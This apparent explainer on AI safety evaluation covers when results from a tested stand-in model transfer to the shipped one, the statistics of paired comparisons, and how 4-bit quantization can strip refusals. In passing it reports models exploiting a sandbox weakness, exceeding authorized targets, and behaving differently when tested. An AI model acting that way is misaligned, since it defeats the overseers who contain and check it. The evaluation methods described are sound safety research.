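# When the studied model differs from the deployed model in AI safety work

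## How a model gets from training to users, and where a different model is studied instead

AI safety evaluations test AI models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run them, today mostly on large language models, and developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. A result describes the model the testers had, and quite often people end up using a different one. The testers may have had an earlier version, the full-size original of a model released in compressed form, a version without safety training, or one in which researchers deliberately planted a fault to see whether they could find it.

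A *stand-in* is a model that researchers study in place of the one users get. The *shipped model* is the exact combination of weights, numerical format, software and safeguards that users get. A finding about a stand-in *transfers* if it also holds, within a stated margin, for the shipped model. A *transfer test* is a measurement on both models that could show that the finding does not transfer.

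### From training to product

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists four steps in building an AI system: sourcing data, pretraining, post-training, and integrating the resulting model into a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds deployment and the updates that follow it.

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets its strength, and a large model has billions of weights. The weights store what the model learned in training, so anyone who has the file of weights has the model. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of that text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International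 AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant.

Post-training supplies that. Its main method is *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a trained model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Other methods reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. Post-training shapes much of the behaviour that safety tests measure, including *refusal*, a reply that declines a request. Fine-tuning can alter all the weights, or it can leave them frozen and train a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*, most often by a method named LoRA. Adapters take little compute to train and are easy to remove, so they are a convenient way to turn one model into many variants.

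The studied model can already differ from the shipped model during training. Developers save *snapshots* (also called checkpoints), each the state of the weights at one moment in training, and testers may receive one before training ends. Developers also keep versions separate from the main line of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, mentions a *helpful-only* version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. According to the card, its figures come from the final snapshots unless the text specifies otherwise. Practice varies, and OpenAI's system card for its o1 models includes results from a near-final checkpoint as well as a released version (see the section *Scope of testing*).

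The *release candidate* is the snapshot that the developer intends to release unless testing reveals a reason not to. Someone may compress it before it reaches users. *Numerical precision* is the number of bits that store each weight. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, and this size determines how many chips it needs. *Quantization* lowers the precision, rounding nearly every weight slightly. *Pruning* deletes weights, or whole parts of the network, that seem to contribute little. *Distillation* goes further and trains a "student" model, usually smaller, on the outputs of a "teacher", so the student has its own weights and learns only from the teacher's behaviour. A *build* is a particular file of weights in one numerical format, and a single named model can circulate in many builds.

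Serving software then loads the build onto chips and produces replies. Often a hosting company runs this software, not the developer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared seven such hosts and found that only one, Together AI, publicly discloses the numerical precision of the models it serves. Together AI runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq offers the same weights at an undisclosed precision. A tester who used one of these two hosts cannot tell from public documents whether the other's customers get the same build.

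The last layer, added around the model, includes the system prompt and safety filters. A *system prompt* is the operator's standing instructions, placed ahead of whatever the user types. *Safety filters*, or classifiers, are separate programs that check requests and replies and block harmful ones. Both change what users see without changing the model's weights. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filtering that OpenAI's own programming interface lacks, as Abraham and Bucknall note, though the underlying GPT-5 models are the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted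 organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. "The model" is therefore ambiguous in a safety report unless the report also specifies the safeguards.

After release, a developer can still change the weights, the prompt or the filters without changing the product name. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the safety documents. This is not evidence that any particular developer served something other than what it tested.

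### Which of the two models was modified

Sometimes developers study a modified model and release the original. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it without production safeguards to learn how well it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Customers get the model with the safeguards on.

The reverse also happens, when researchers study the original model and users get a modified one. This is the case when researchers test an earlier snapshot and the developer then continues training, or when the developer publishes a model's weights and others modify them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how others fine-tune such a model, quantize it, merge it with other models or wrap it in software that lets it act on its own, and then pass on the result. They conclude that an evaluation of the original does not transfer to these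 derivatives, but the experiments they cite are about fine-tuning. In one, researchers used an adapter to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In others, even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safety training. These experiments are good evidence that an evaluation *can* fail to carry over, and that a determined person can make it fail for little money. They don't show what happens when someone only quantizes a model to 4 bits, so they don't establish a blanket rule that nothing transfers.

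The likely error depends on whether the studied model or the deployed model is the altered one. Removing safeguards for a test usually makes the results look worse than anything users will encounter, so a reassuring result is some evidence of safety, unless the removal also damaged the model's abilities. Testing a well-behaved original when users get a derivative tends to make the deployed model look safer than it is. A lab that removes safeguards from its own model can check the difference by running the same prompts through both versions, but someone who downloads and alters a published model may have neither the original tests nor any reason to repeat them.

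Some pairs fit neither description well. Two models fine-tuned separately from one base model are siblings, and neither is a modification of the other.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

The plainest reason to study a different model is cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a researcher who wants to know how a change in training affects safety will work on a small model or fine-tune an existing one. Testing can also require a large number of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 independent prompts to bring the chance of seeing none below 5 percent. At one in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956. A developer with several builds and several filter settings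 would have to run that many prompts on each, and so has a strong incentive to test one and argue that the result applies to the rest.

Outsiders also have limited access to closed models. Methods that examine a network's internals require its weights, which the developers of these models do not release. Contracts can restrict even external testing. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking outright or have clauses on competing products that could plausibly cover it.

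A model can also change between testing and release. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological misuse, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, and the model was public on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. The early figure was correct for the configuration SecureBio had and led to a repair, but it would have misled anyone who took it for the behaviour of the product.

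Researchers use other stand-ins because the deployed model is unsuitable for the study. A model that refuses to write attack code reveals little about whether it could, so researchers use helpful-only versions. Some interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a network, require researchers to first rebuild part of the network in a simpler form. To test a detector of hidden flaws, researchers need a model that they know has one. They can't be sure that a finished product has a particular hidden flaw, so they train a flaw into a model and call the result a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

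### What a finding asserts, and what it needs in order to transfer

How closely the studied model must resemble the deployed one depends on what kind of claim the finding is, or its *claim type*. Five types cover most safety work.

A **rate** is a claim about how often something happens, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. If the stand-in refuses 99 percent of such requests and the shipped model refuses 98 percent, the shipped model lets through twice as many. By Kaur's figures, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful reply puts the harm rate below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence, but a difference of one percentage point between the two models would be larger than that bound. To use a stand-in's rate for the shipped model, the two need to agree closely on the same prompts with the same scoring, because, as Kaur points out, the number depends on the test procedure as well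 as on the model. Their safeguards need to match too. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases on a test with difficult or impossible tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI tested Sol without production safeguards, so the 48 percent is a stand-in's rate and does not measure how often the product that customers had would have done the same.

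A **ceiling** is a claim about the most a model can do. Anthropic reported, for example, that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an influence operation autonomously. The stand-in must be at least as capable as the shipped model, and it may be more capable. A developer can therefore report the highest score from several snapshots as a ceiling, though the same number would be useless as a rate. It is harder to show that the testers got the best out of the stand-in, because a model that could do a task under better prompting is almost as likely to fail as one that could not. Kaur argues that for rare behaviour, more prompts of the same kind barely help. The test must also be hard enough that capable models do not score near its maximum. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold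 for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the evaluation appeared saturated.

A claim of **possibility** is that a behaviour can arise at all. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner of Anthropic saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in, to read files outside it. One sound observation is enough to establish that a model of this sort can do such a thing. According to Kaur, if the procedure would falsely report such a case with probability ε, one reproduced case multiplies the odds that the ability is real by 1/ε, so a false-alarm chance of one in twenty gives a factor of twenty. The studied model needs little resemblance to the shipped model, but it has to come about in a way that could plausibly happen to a real model. Claiming that the shipped model does this, or does it often, is a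 different claim that needs new evidence.

A **mechanism** claim is about how a network works internally, for example that a particular circuit (a group of connected units) produces the refusals. It transfers if the corresponding parts do the same job in the shipped model. Matching outputs cannot establish that, because two networks can produce the same reply in different ways. A researcher has to intervene, for instance by switching off the corresponding parts in the shipped model and checking whether its refusals stop too.

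The last kind of claim is that a **method** works, for example that a detector finds hidden flaws. Testers need to know how often the detector fires on a model that has the flaw and how often it fires on a model that does not. They get the first rate from what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to have the property in question. If the rates are 90 and 10 percent, a single run in which the detector stays silent multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine. If both rates are 90 percent, silence is not evidence either way. For the method to transfer, both rates have to hold on the shipped model, where nobody knows in advance whether a flaw exists or what form it would take. The flaw planted in the reference model must therefore resemble a natural one in whatever feature the detector picks up. Kaur adds that if the shipped model behaves differently when it detects that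 it is being tested, the detection rate from the reference model will be too high.

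## How to measure whether two models behave alike

A safety figure from a stand-in can miss the shipped model's true figure for two reasons, and the total error is their sum:

error = sampling error + model gap

*Sampling error* is the difference between the rate measured in the test and the stand-in's true rate, which is the rate it would show over an unlimited supply of similar prompts. It shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a tester needs four times as many to halve it. The *model gap* is the difference between the true rates of the stand-in and the shipped model. Running more prompts on the stand-in does not change this gap.

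In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested Meta's small model Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's refusals. The original 16-bit model complied with 45.0 percent of them and a 4-bit build with 34.8 percent. A developer who tested only the original and shipped the 4-bit build would overestimate the product's compliance rate by roughly ten points. Using 40,000 prompts instead of 400 would narrow the 95 percent confidence interval around 45.0 from about 4.9 points each way to half a point, but it would not correct that error.

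Confidence intervals in safety reports normally cover only sampling error. Kaur compares this with the use of surrogate endpoints in medicine, which are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for an outcome such as stroke. A very large trial can establish a drug's effect on blood pressure precisely, but finding out whether the drug prevents strokes takes separate evidence.

### The paired comparison

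To measure the gap, a tester has to run both models. The efficient way is to give them the same prompts, with the same settings and the same scoring, and to compare the labels prompt by prompt. Each prompt then falls into one of four cells. For Kaya's 400 prompts they are:

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Original complied** | 126 | 54 |
| **Original did not comply** | 13 | 207 |

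The *shift* is the difference between the two rates, here (13 − 54) / 400, or −10.3 percentage points. *Churn* is the share of prompts on which the labels differ in either direction, here (13 + 54) / 400, or 16.8 percent. Shift is never larger than churn, and it can be much smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel.

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such a table in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it to language models. Only the 67 prompts on which the models disagree matter to it. If the two models have the same true rate, each disagreement is equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test therefore asks how often 67 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 54 to 13:

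p = 2 × [C(67,0) + C(67,1) + … + C(67,13)] / 2⁶⁷

C(67,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 67. The result is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, less than one in two million, so chance is not a plausible explanation. When disagreements are few, the exact test is too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that with up to 100 pairs, the test's false alarm rate was at most about 3.7 percent, compared with a nominal 5 percent. This caution makes the test less able to detect real differences. The paper recommends the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from p. In one of its medical examples, with disagreements of 6 against 16, this lowers p from 0.053 to 0.035. A tester looking for a safety regression has good reason to prefer the mid-p version.

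A p-value doesn't measure the size of the shift, so the tester also needs a confidence interval. The standard error of the shift is √((churn − shift²) / n), which is 2.0 points here. If Kaya had treated the two runs as unrelated samples, it would have been 3.4 points. Kübler and colleagues calculate that in a typical comparison, with accuracy near 50 percent and churn near 10 percent, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so testers mistake real degradations for noise.

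Kaya used a bootstrap interval, which needs no formula. This meant drawing 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's two labels together, then recalculating the shift. Kaya repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the shifts ran from −14.0 to −6.2 points. If several prompts are rewordings of one question, the tester should draw whole questions with all their rewordings, because rewordings carry less information than independent prompts.

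### Answers that flip while the score stays flat

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) brought wide attention to churn. The paper compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with versions compressed by six quantization schemes, using seven benchmarks. Accuracy generally stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the paper calls *flips*.

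Dutta and colleagues traced the near-perfect cancellation to the margin between the probabilities of a model's best and second-best options. This margin tends to be smaller for wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. In a 4-bit build of Llama 2 70B, 13.2 percent of the original's wrong answers changed, against 5.0 percent of its right ones. Without this difference, a random disturbance would be expected to break more answers than it repairs, because only one of a question's four options is right.

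Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in public records of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Median churn was 12.0 percent, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In the 145 comparisons where both models had the same score, median churn was still 7.2 percent. Recent releases from one vendor had about a third of the churn of hobbyists' builds of 2023-era models, but the ratio of churn to accuracy change was just over five in both groups.

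This cancellation is common on knowledge questions, but refusals may not follow the same pattern. Kaya's disagreements, for example, split 54 to 13. The overall refusal rate can also stay flat when something important has changed. If a build newly answers ten questions about pathogens and newly refuses ten about swearing, the overall shift is zero. Testers can guard against this by choosing the categories that matter beforehand and calculating the shift for each.

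### Null builds

Kübler and colleagues object that Dutta and colleagues overlooked how often answers flip even when the model is unchanged. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip, the serving software and which other requests the chip is handling. A tiny difference can change one early word, and with it the rest of the reply.

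To measure this background, the tester runs the same comparison on a *null build*, a variant changed so slightly that no real effect is expected. Kaya used 8-bit builds of three small models as null builds, in a test that supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. The 8-bit builds assigned ordinary text almost the same likelihood as the originals did, but only 7 to 35 percent of their replies matched the originals' exactly, and the label changed on 3.0 to 10.1 percent of prompts. The rates moved by no more than 1.2 points, and every interval for the change included zero.

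Those runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Most products choose tokens partly at random. When Kaya sampled this way, two runs of identical Llama weights disagreed on 18.9 percent of prompts, and the original and the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4 percent. Nearly all of the second figure is therefore background, and reporting it alone would overstate the effect of the 4-bit build. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that corrects for background by counting only the flips beyond those that a restart or a change of software or batch produces.

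The assumption that a null build behaves like the original can be wrong. In different serving software, an 8-bit Llama build complied 2.8 points less often than its original. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests Kaya ran, but it is a reason to use more than one null build.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two models have equal rates. Small samples rarely do. On the prompts with a supplied opening, the 4-bit Llama build's compliance rate, based on human labels, shifted by +0.7 points. This shift was not significant, but its 90 percent interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, so the data were compatible with the build complying nine points less often or ten points more often.

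Very large tests can lead to the opposite mistake. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many trials, even an effect too small to matter produces an interval that excludes chance, so the paper tested for equivalence instead.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, which came from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The tester first sets an *equivalence margin*, the largest shift that still counts as no meaningful difference. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a shift below minus the margin and one to rule out a shift above plus the margin, and can claim equivalence only if both succeed. With each test at the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking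 that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the shift lies between those two limits.

A comparison can therefore end in four ways: different, equivalent, both different and equivalent (a real shift too small to matter), or undetermined. Kaya set the margin at 5 points. With an AI judge's labels on all 562 prompts, the 4-bit Llama build's 90 percent interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0, so the build was equivalent to the original. With the human labels, which covered only a sample, the same comparison was undetermined.

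Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the choice of margin. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), an evaluation of AI mathematics tutors, compared success rates for 15 pairs of test conditions. All 15 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 10 points, but only three were with a margin of 5. A tester who has already seen the data can always pick a margin wide enough to show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore treats a margin calculated from the data as an exclusion bound, meaning that effects beyond it are unlikely. Someone still has to decide whether an effect just inside the bound would be acceptable. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none used a margin set in advance.

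When theory gives no guidance on the margin, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This is a poor fallback for safety work because a lab that runs fewer tests gets a wider margin and may ignore larger differences. The margin should depend on the harm at stake. A margin of five percentage points may be tolerable when the original model complies with 45 percent of jailbreaks, but if it complies with 1 percent, a five-point rise makes harmful replies six times as common.

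### How many prompts it takes

If the true shift is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × churn / margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent error rate of each one-sided test. The 1.282 corresponds to a 10 percent chance of failure on each side, because both tests must succeed and the permitted 20 percent chance of failure is split between them. The number of prompts needed also depends on churn, which determines the variance of the shift. With 10 percent churn, a margin of 5 points needs about 343 prompts and a margin of 1 point needs about 8,570.

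| Churn | Margin 5 points | Margin 2 points | Margin 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172 | 1,070 | 4,280 |
| 10% | 343 | 2,140 | 8,570 |
| 20% | 686 | 4,280 | 17,130 |

These numbers rise if the true shift is not zero. If the shipped model differs by 2 points, a 5-point margin leaves 3 points of room, and with 10 percent churn the test needs about 690 prompts instead of 343. The number of prompts needed grows without limit as the true shift approaches the margin.

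Singh publishes similar tables for eleven families of benchmarks, based on the churn in the public records. A benchmark's difficulty is a poor predictor of how many items it needs. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, needs about a third as many items as the easier general-knowledge test MMLU, because compressed models show less churn on it. But Singh's formula uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282, so its counts give about a 60 percent chance of success at zero true shift, not the stated 80 percent. Multiplying the counts by 1.39 corrects the error, which raises the count for MMLU at a 2-point margin from 2,164 to about 3,000.

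### Behaviours too rare to compare

Suppose both models give a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000. Churn is then at most 0.2 percent. To rule out a doubling of the harmful-reply rate, the margin must be 0.1 percentage points, and at that churn the formula gives a sample size of about 17,000 prompts for each model. If the rate is one in 10,000, the sample size rises to about 170,000.

Often the tester sees no harmful replies. The *rule of three*, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, estimates how high the harm rate could still be. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of missing it in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 prompts with no harmful reply, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Kaur's figure of 2,995 prompts for a harm rate of one in 1,000 follows from the same calculation.

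If neither model produces harm on 300 test prompts, that is weak evidence that the two behave alike. Suppose the stand-in produces harm on two in a million prompts and the shipped model on two in a thousand. More than half of all 300-prompt comparisons would still find no harm from either model. The bootstrap is misleading here because every resample of 300 identical pairs gives a difference of zero, so the interval has no width and falls within any equivalence margin. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit of 1 percentage point on churn, the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ.

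Kaur proposes a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a red-team procedure, in which testers actively search for failures, finds one in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the question is whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that, Kaur calculates that one run that finds no failure is as informative as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list that produce no harmful response.

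### Why closeness in likelihood does not settle the matter

Developers often check a compressed model with less effort by comparing the probabilities that it and the original assign to text. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the original's probability to the compressed model's, averaged over text the original would produce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A divergence of zero means that the two distributions are identical. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences at each token.

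Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on behaviour:

change in the probability of any event ≤ √(KL / 2)

The event can be anything that depends on the reply, including whether it complies with a harmful request. Even a small divergence of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 0.64 nats over 128 tokens. The square root of half that is 0.57, so the inequality allows the event's probability to shift by about 57 percentage points. At 0.038 nats per token, the total is 4.86 nats and the limit exceeds 100 points, so the inequality doesn't rule out any shift. To guarantee a shift below 5 points over 128 tokens, the divergence would have to stay under about 0.00004 nats per token.

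These are worst-case limits, not predictions. Both figures come from Kaya's Llama experiments. The 4-bit build lost 0.038 nats per token, and its compliance rate fell by 10.3 points. An experimental version with half the rounding error lost 0.005 nats per token, and its compliance rate fell by 5.8 points. These losses only estimate the divergence, because Kaya measured them on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts, and the divergence on jailbreak prompts may differ. Still, a 5.8-point drop at a loss most quality checks would ignore shows that the danger exists in practice.

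Average behaviour is more regular than the worst case. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed closely followed *total variation*, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. KL divergence tracked this share only after taking its square root, and the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and texts. In about 11 percent of comparisons between reports that used different models and texts, the most probable token changed more often in the copy with the lower KL divergence.

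Even a perfect count of changed tokens would not show whether the changes did harm. Almeida Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B at the same divergence and nearly the same rate of token changes. One pruned model lost 33.3 points on a mathematics benchmark, while the other gained 4.8. According to Almeida Felicio, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) likewise found that KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree but not in which direction. Almeida Felicio did not test fine-tuned models, and there is less reason to expect regularity in them, since fine-tuning pushes behaviour in a chosen direction while rounding mostly resembles noise. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the standard software function for computing KL divergence is least accurate for the quantized models closest to the original, which developers most want to certify.

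### Errors made by AI judges

All of these calculations take the labels as given. With thousands of replies to score, testers usually leave the labelling to another language model, the *judge*, whose verdicts can depend on details that should not matter. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models as judges of Korean customer-support dialogues and reworded the scoring rules from positive to negative form. The rewording changed 12 to 14 percent of verdicts on average. With Korean-language rules, the figure for individual judges ranged from 3.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3 percent for GPT-5.4 nano.

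Simple automatic scoring can also be unreliable. In one of Singh's tests, a strict filter rejected mathematics answers that had a dollar sign before the number. A looser filter raised the score on the same replies from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

A constant error rate does not cancel out of a comparison. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of the harmful replies and correctly clears a share *c* of the harmless ones, for both models alike. Then:

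measured shift = (s + c − 1) × true shift

When *s* is 70 percent and *c* is 95 percent, a true shift of 7 points is measured as about 4.6 points, just inside a 5-point margin. A poor judge therefore makes it easier to declare two models equivalent. Its random mistakes also add churn, however, so the comparison needs more prompts.

Errors that differ between the models are worse, because they can create a false shift or hide a real one. If both models give harmful replies to 40 percent of prompts, and the judge catches 80 percent of one model's and 70 percent of the other's, the measured rates will differ by 4 points even though the true rates are the same. This can happen whenever one model writes longer, vaguer or more hesitant replies. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit quantization raised the rate of harmful replies by 6.2 points according to Kaya's judge, but by 19.4 points according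 to human labels. Much of the disagreement was over replies that the 128-token limit had cut off. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if harmful content had appeared, whereas the human labelers counted replies that had clearly begun to supply it.

Human labelling of every reply is rarely affordable, so Kaya labelled a sample without knowing which build had written which reply. The sample included all 250 pairs on which the judge's labels differed and 150 random pairs on which they agreed, weighted to represent the full set. This concentrates the labelling on pairs where the judge found a difference, but the agreeing pairs still matter because the judge may have missed differences there. For Qwen2.5-3B, 25 pairs represented 393 in which the judge labelled both replies harmless, which is one reason the 95 percent interval around the 19.4-point estimate was wide, from 6.0 to 33.4.

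## Quantized copies

Most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies of a 16-bit original. Kaya notes that a third party often makes the copy with a single command, and that usually the only check is on general ability. The developer's safety tests were run on the original. Audits of whether such copies still refuse the same requests have found that some refuse less than the original, some refuse more, and many show no clear change. The way quantization rounds the model's weights explains a good part of these differences.

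### Rounding to 4 bits

Four bits can encode sixteen values, the whole numbers from 0 to 15. A quantizer, the program that rounds the weights, divides them into small groups, often of 64, and sets sixteen evenly spaced levels for each group. Along with the 4-bit numbers, it stores each group's lowest level and *scale*, the distance between adjacent levels.

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen levels have fifteen gaps between them, so the scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. For a weight w, the quantizer stores the whole number nearest to (w + 0.30) / 0.05. When the model runs, the software multiplies that number by 0.05 and subtracts 0.30 to approximate the original weight.

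| Original weight | (w + 0.30) / 0.05 | Stored number | Recovered weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.14 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| −0.23 | 1.4 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| 0.31 | 12.2 | 12 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

No error in this group can exceed 0.025, half the scale. But one unusually large weight makes all the others in its group less accurate. If the largest weight were 1.20, the scale would have to be 0.10, and 0.12 and 0.14 would both become 0.10. With smaller groups, fewer weights are affected, but the groups take more space. The scale and the lowest level use 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight in groups of 64 and a whole bit in groups of 32, so a "4-bit" build of this type uses 4.5 or 5 bits per weight. In the two models that Kaya examined most closely, the error in a typical weight matrix was about 9 percent of the size of the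 matrix, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

### How AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF formats choose values

The simplest method rounds every weight to its nearest level. AWQ and GPTQ can write the same kind of file, but they choose the stored numbers using *calibration data*, a small sample of text that they first run through the model. AWQ scales up the weights of the channels that matter most to the model's computation on that text before rounding, as tianpan.co's *The Quantization Quality Cliff* (2026) describes, to make their rounding error proportionally smaller. It then undoes the scaling in neighbouring layers. GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. A weight can therefore end up some way from its nearest level if that keeps the layer's output closer to the original.

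GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its "k-quant" recipes, with labels such as Q4_K_M, give some parts of the network more bits than others. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found nine number formats in a nominally 2-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B. Most of the network used 2.14 bits per weight, the output layer used 4.53, and the average was 2.79. Ferrara also points out that quantizers allocate bits based on general capability, so the allocation isn't designed to protect anything else.

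Two 4-bit versions of the same model can have errors that are similar in size but very different in pattern. Kaya compared the patterns by their cosine, which is 1 when two sets of errors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The median cosine with the errors from simple rounding was about 0.3 for GPTQ and about 0.1 for MXFP4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels.

### Copies that keep their quality and lose their refusals

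A common shortcut is to check a compressed model's general quality first and run safety tests only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. These covered six models of at most about 7 billion weights, a range of GGUF builds, and eleven 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Each combination took the same quality tests, which mostly scored how closely replies matched reference answers, and the same tests of refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

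Kadadekar calls a row a *hidden danger* if quality drops by no more than 2 points while refusal of harmful requests drops by at least 10. Nine rows met this definition, with refusal down by 12 to 68 points. The worst was the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate was 68 points below its baseline even though its main quality score rose by 8.5 points.

| Format | Builds | Hidden-danger rows | Largest change in refusal by the AI judge's labels (points) |
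|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Losses of 50 points or more are far too large to be measurement noise, and the classifications stayed the same with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The smaller cases are less certain. In the one flagged Q3_K_S row, refusal fell by 13.6 points on the measure that defines the category, but by the first judge's labels no Q3_K_S change exceeded 8.2 points, which is under the threshold. For one Q4_K_M build, the refusal rates from the judge and from a simple search for refusal phrases differed by 65 points. The AWQ and GPTQ rows also lack a control. An 8-bit copy put through the same software would have shown how much of the loss came from rounding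 and how much from the software or the prompt format.

Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is roughly what one would expect if quality and safety were unrelated, since six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3 percent of the time. The hidden-danger rows are stronger evidence, because a developer who relied on the quality scores would have approved nine builds that had lost a substantial part of their refusals.

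### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Kaya's experiments were smaller and better controlled. They covered three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and Kaya fixed the main tests in advance. In the *forced start*, the software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued the reply. Refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, so damage should be easiest to see in this test. In the *free start*, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated its own opening.

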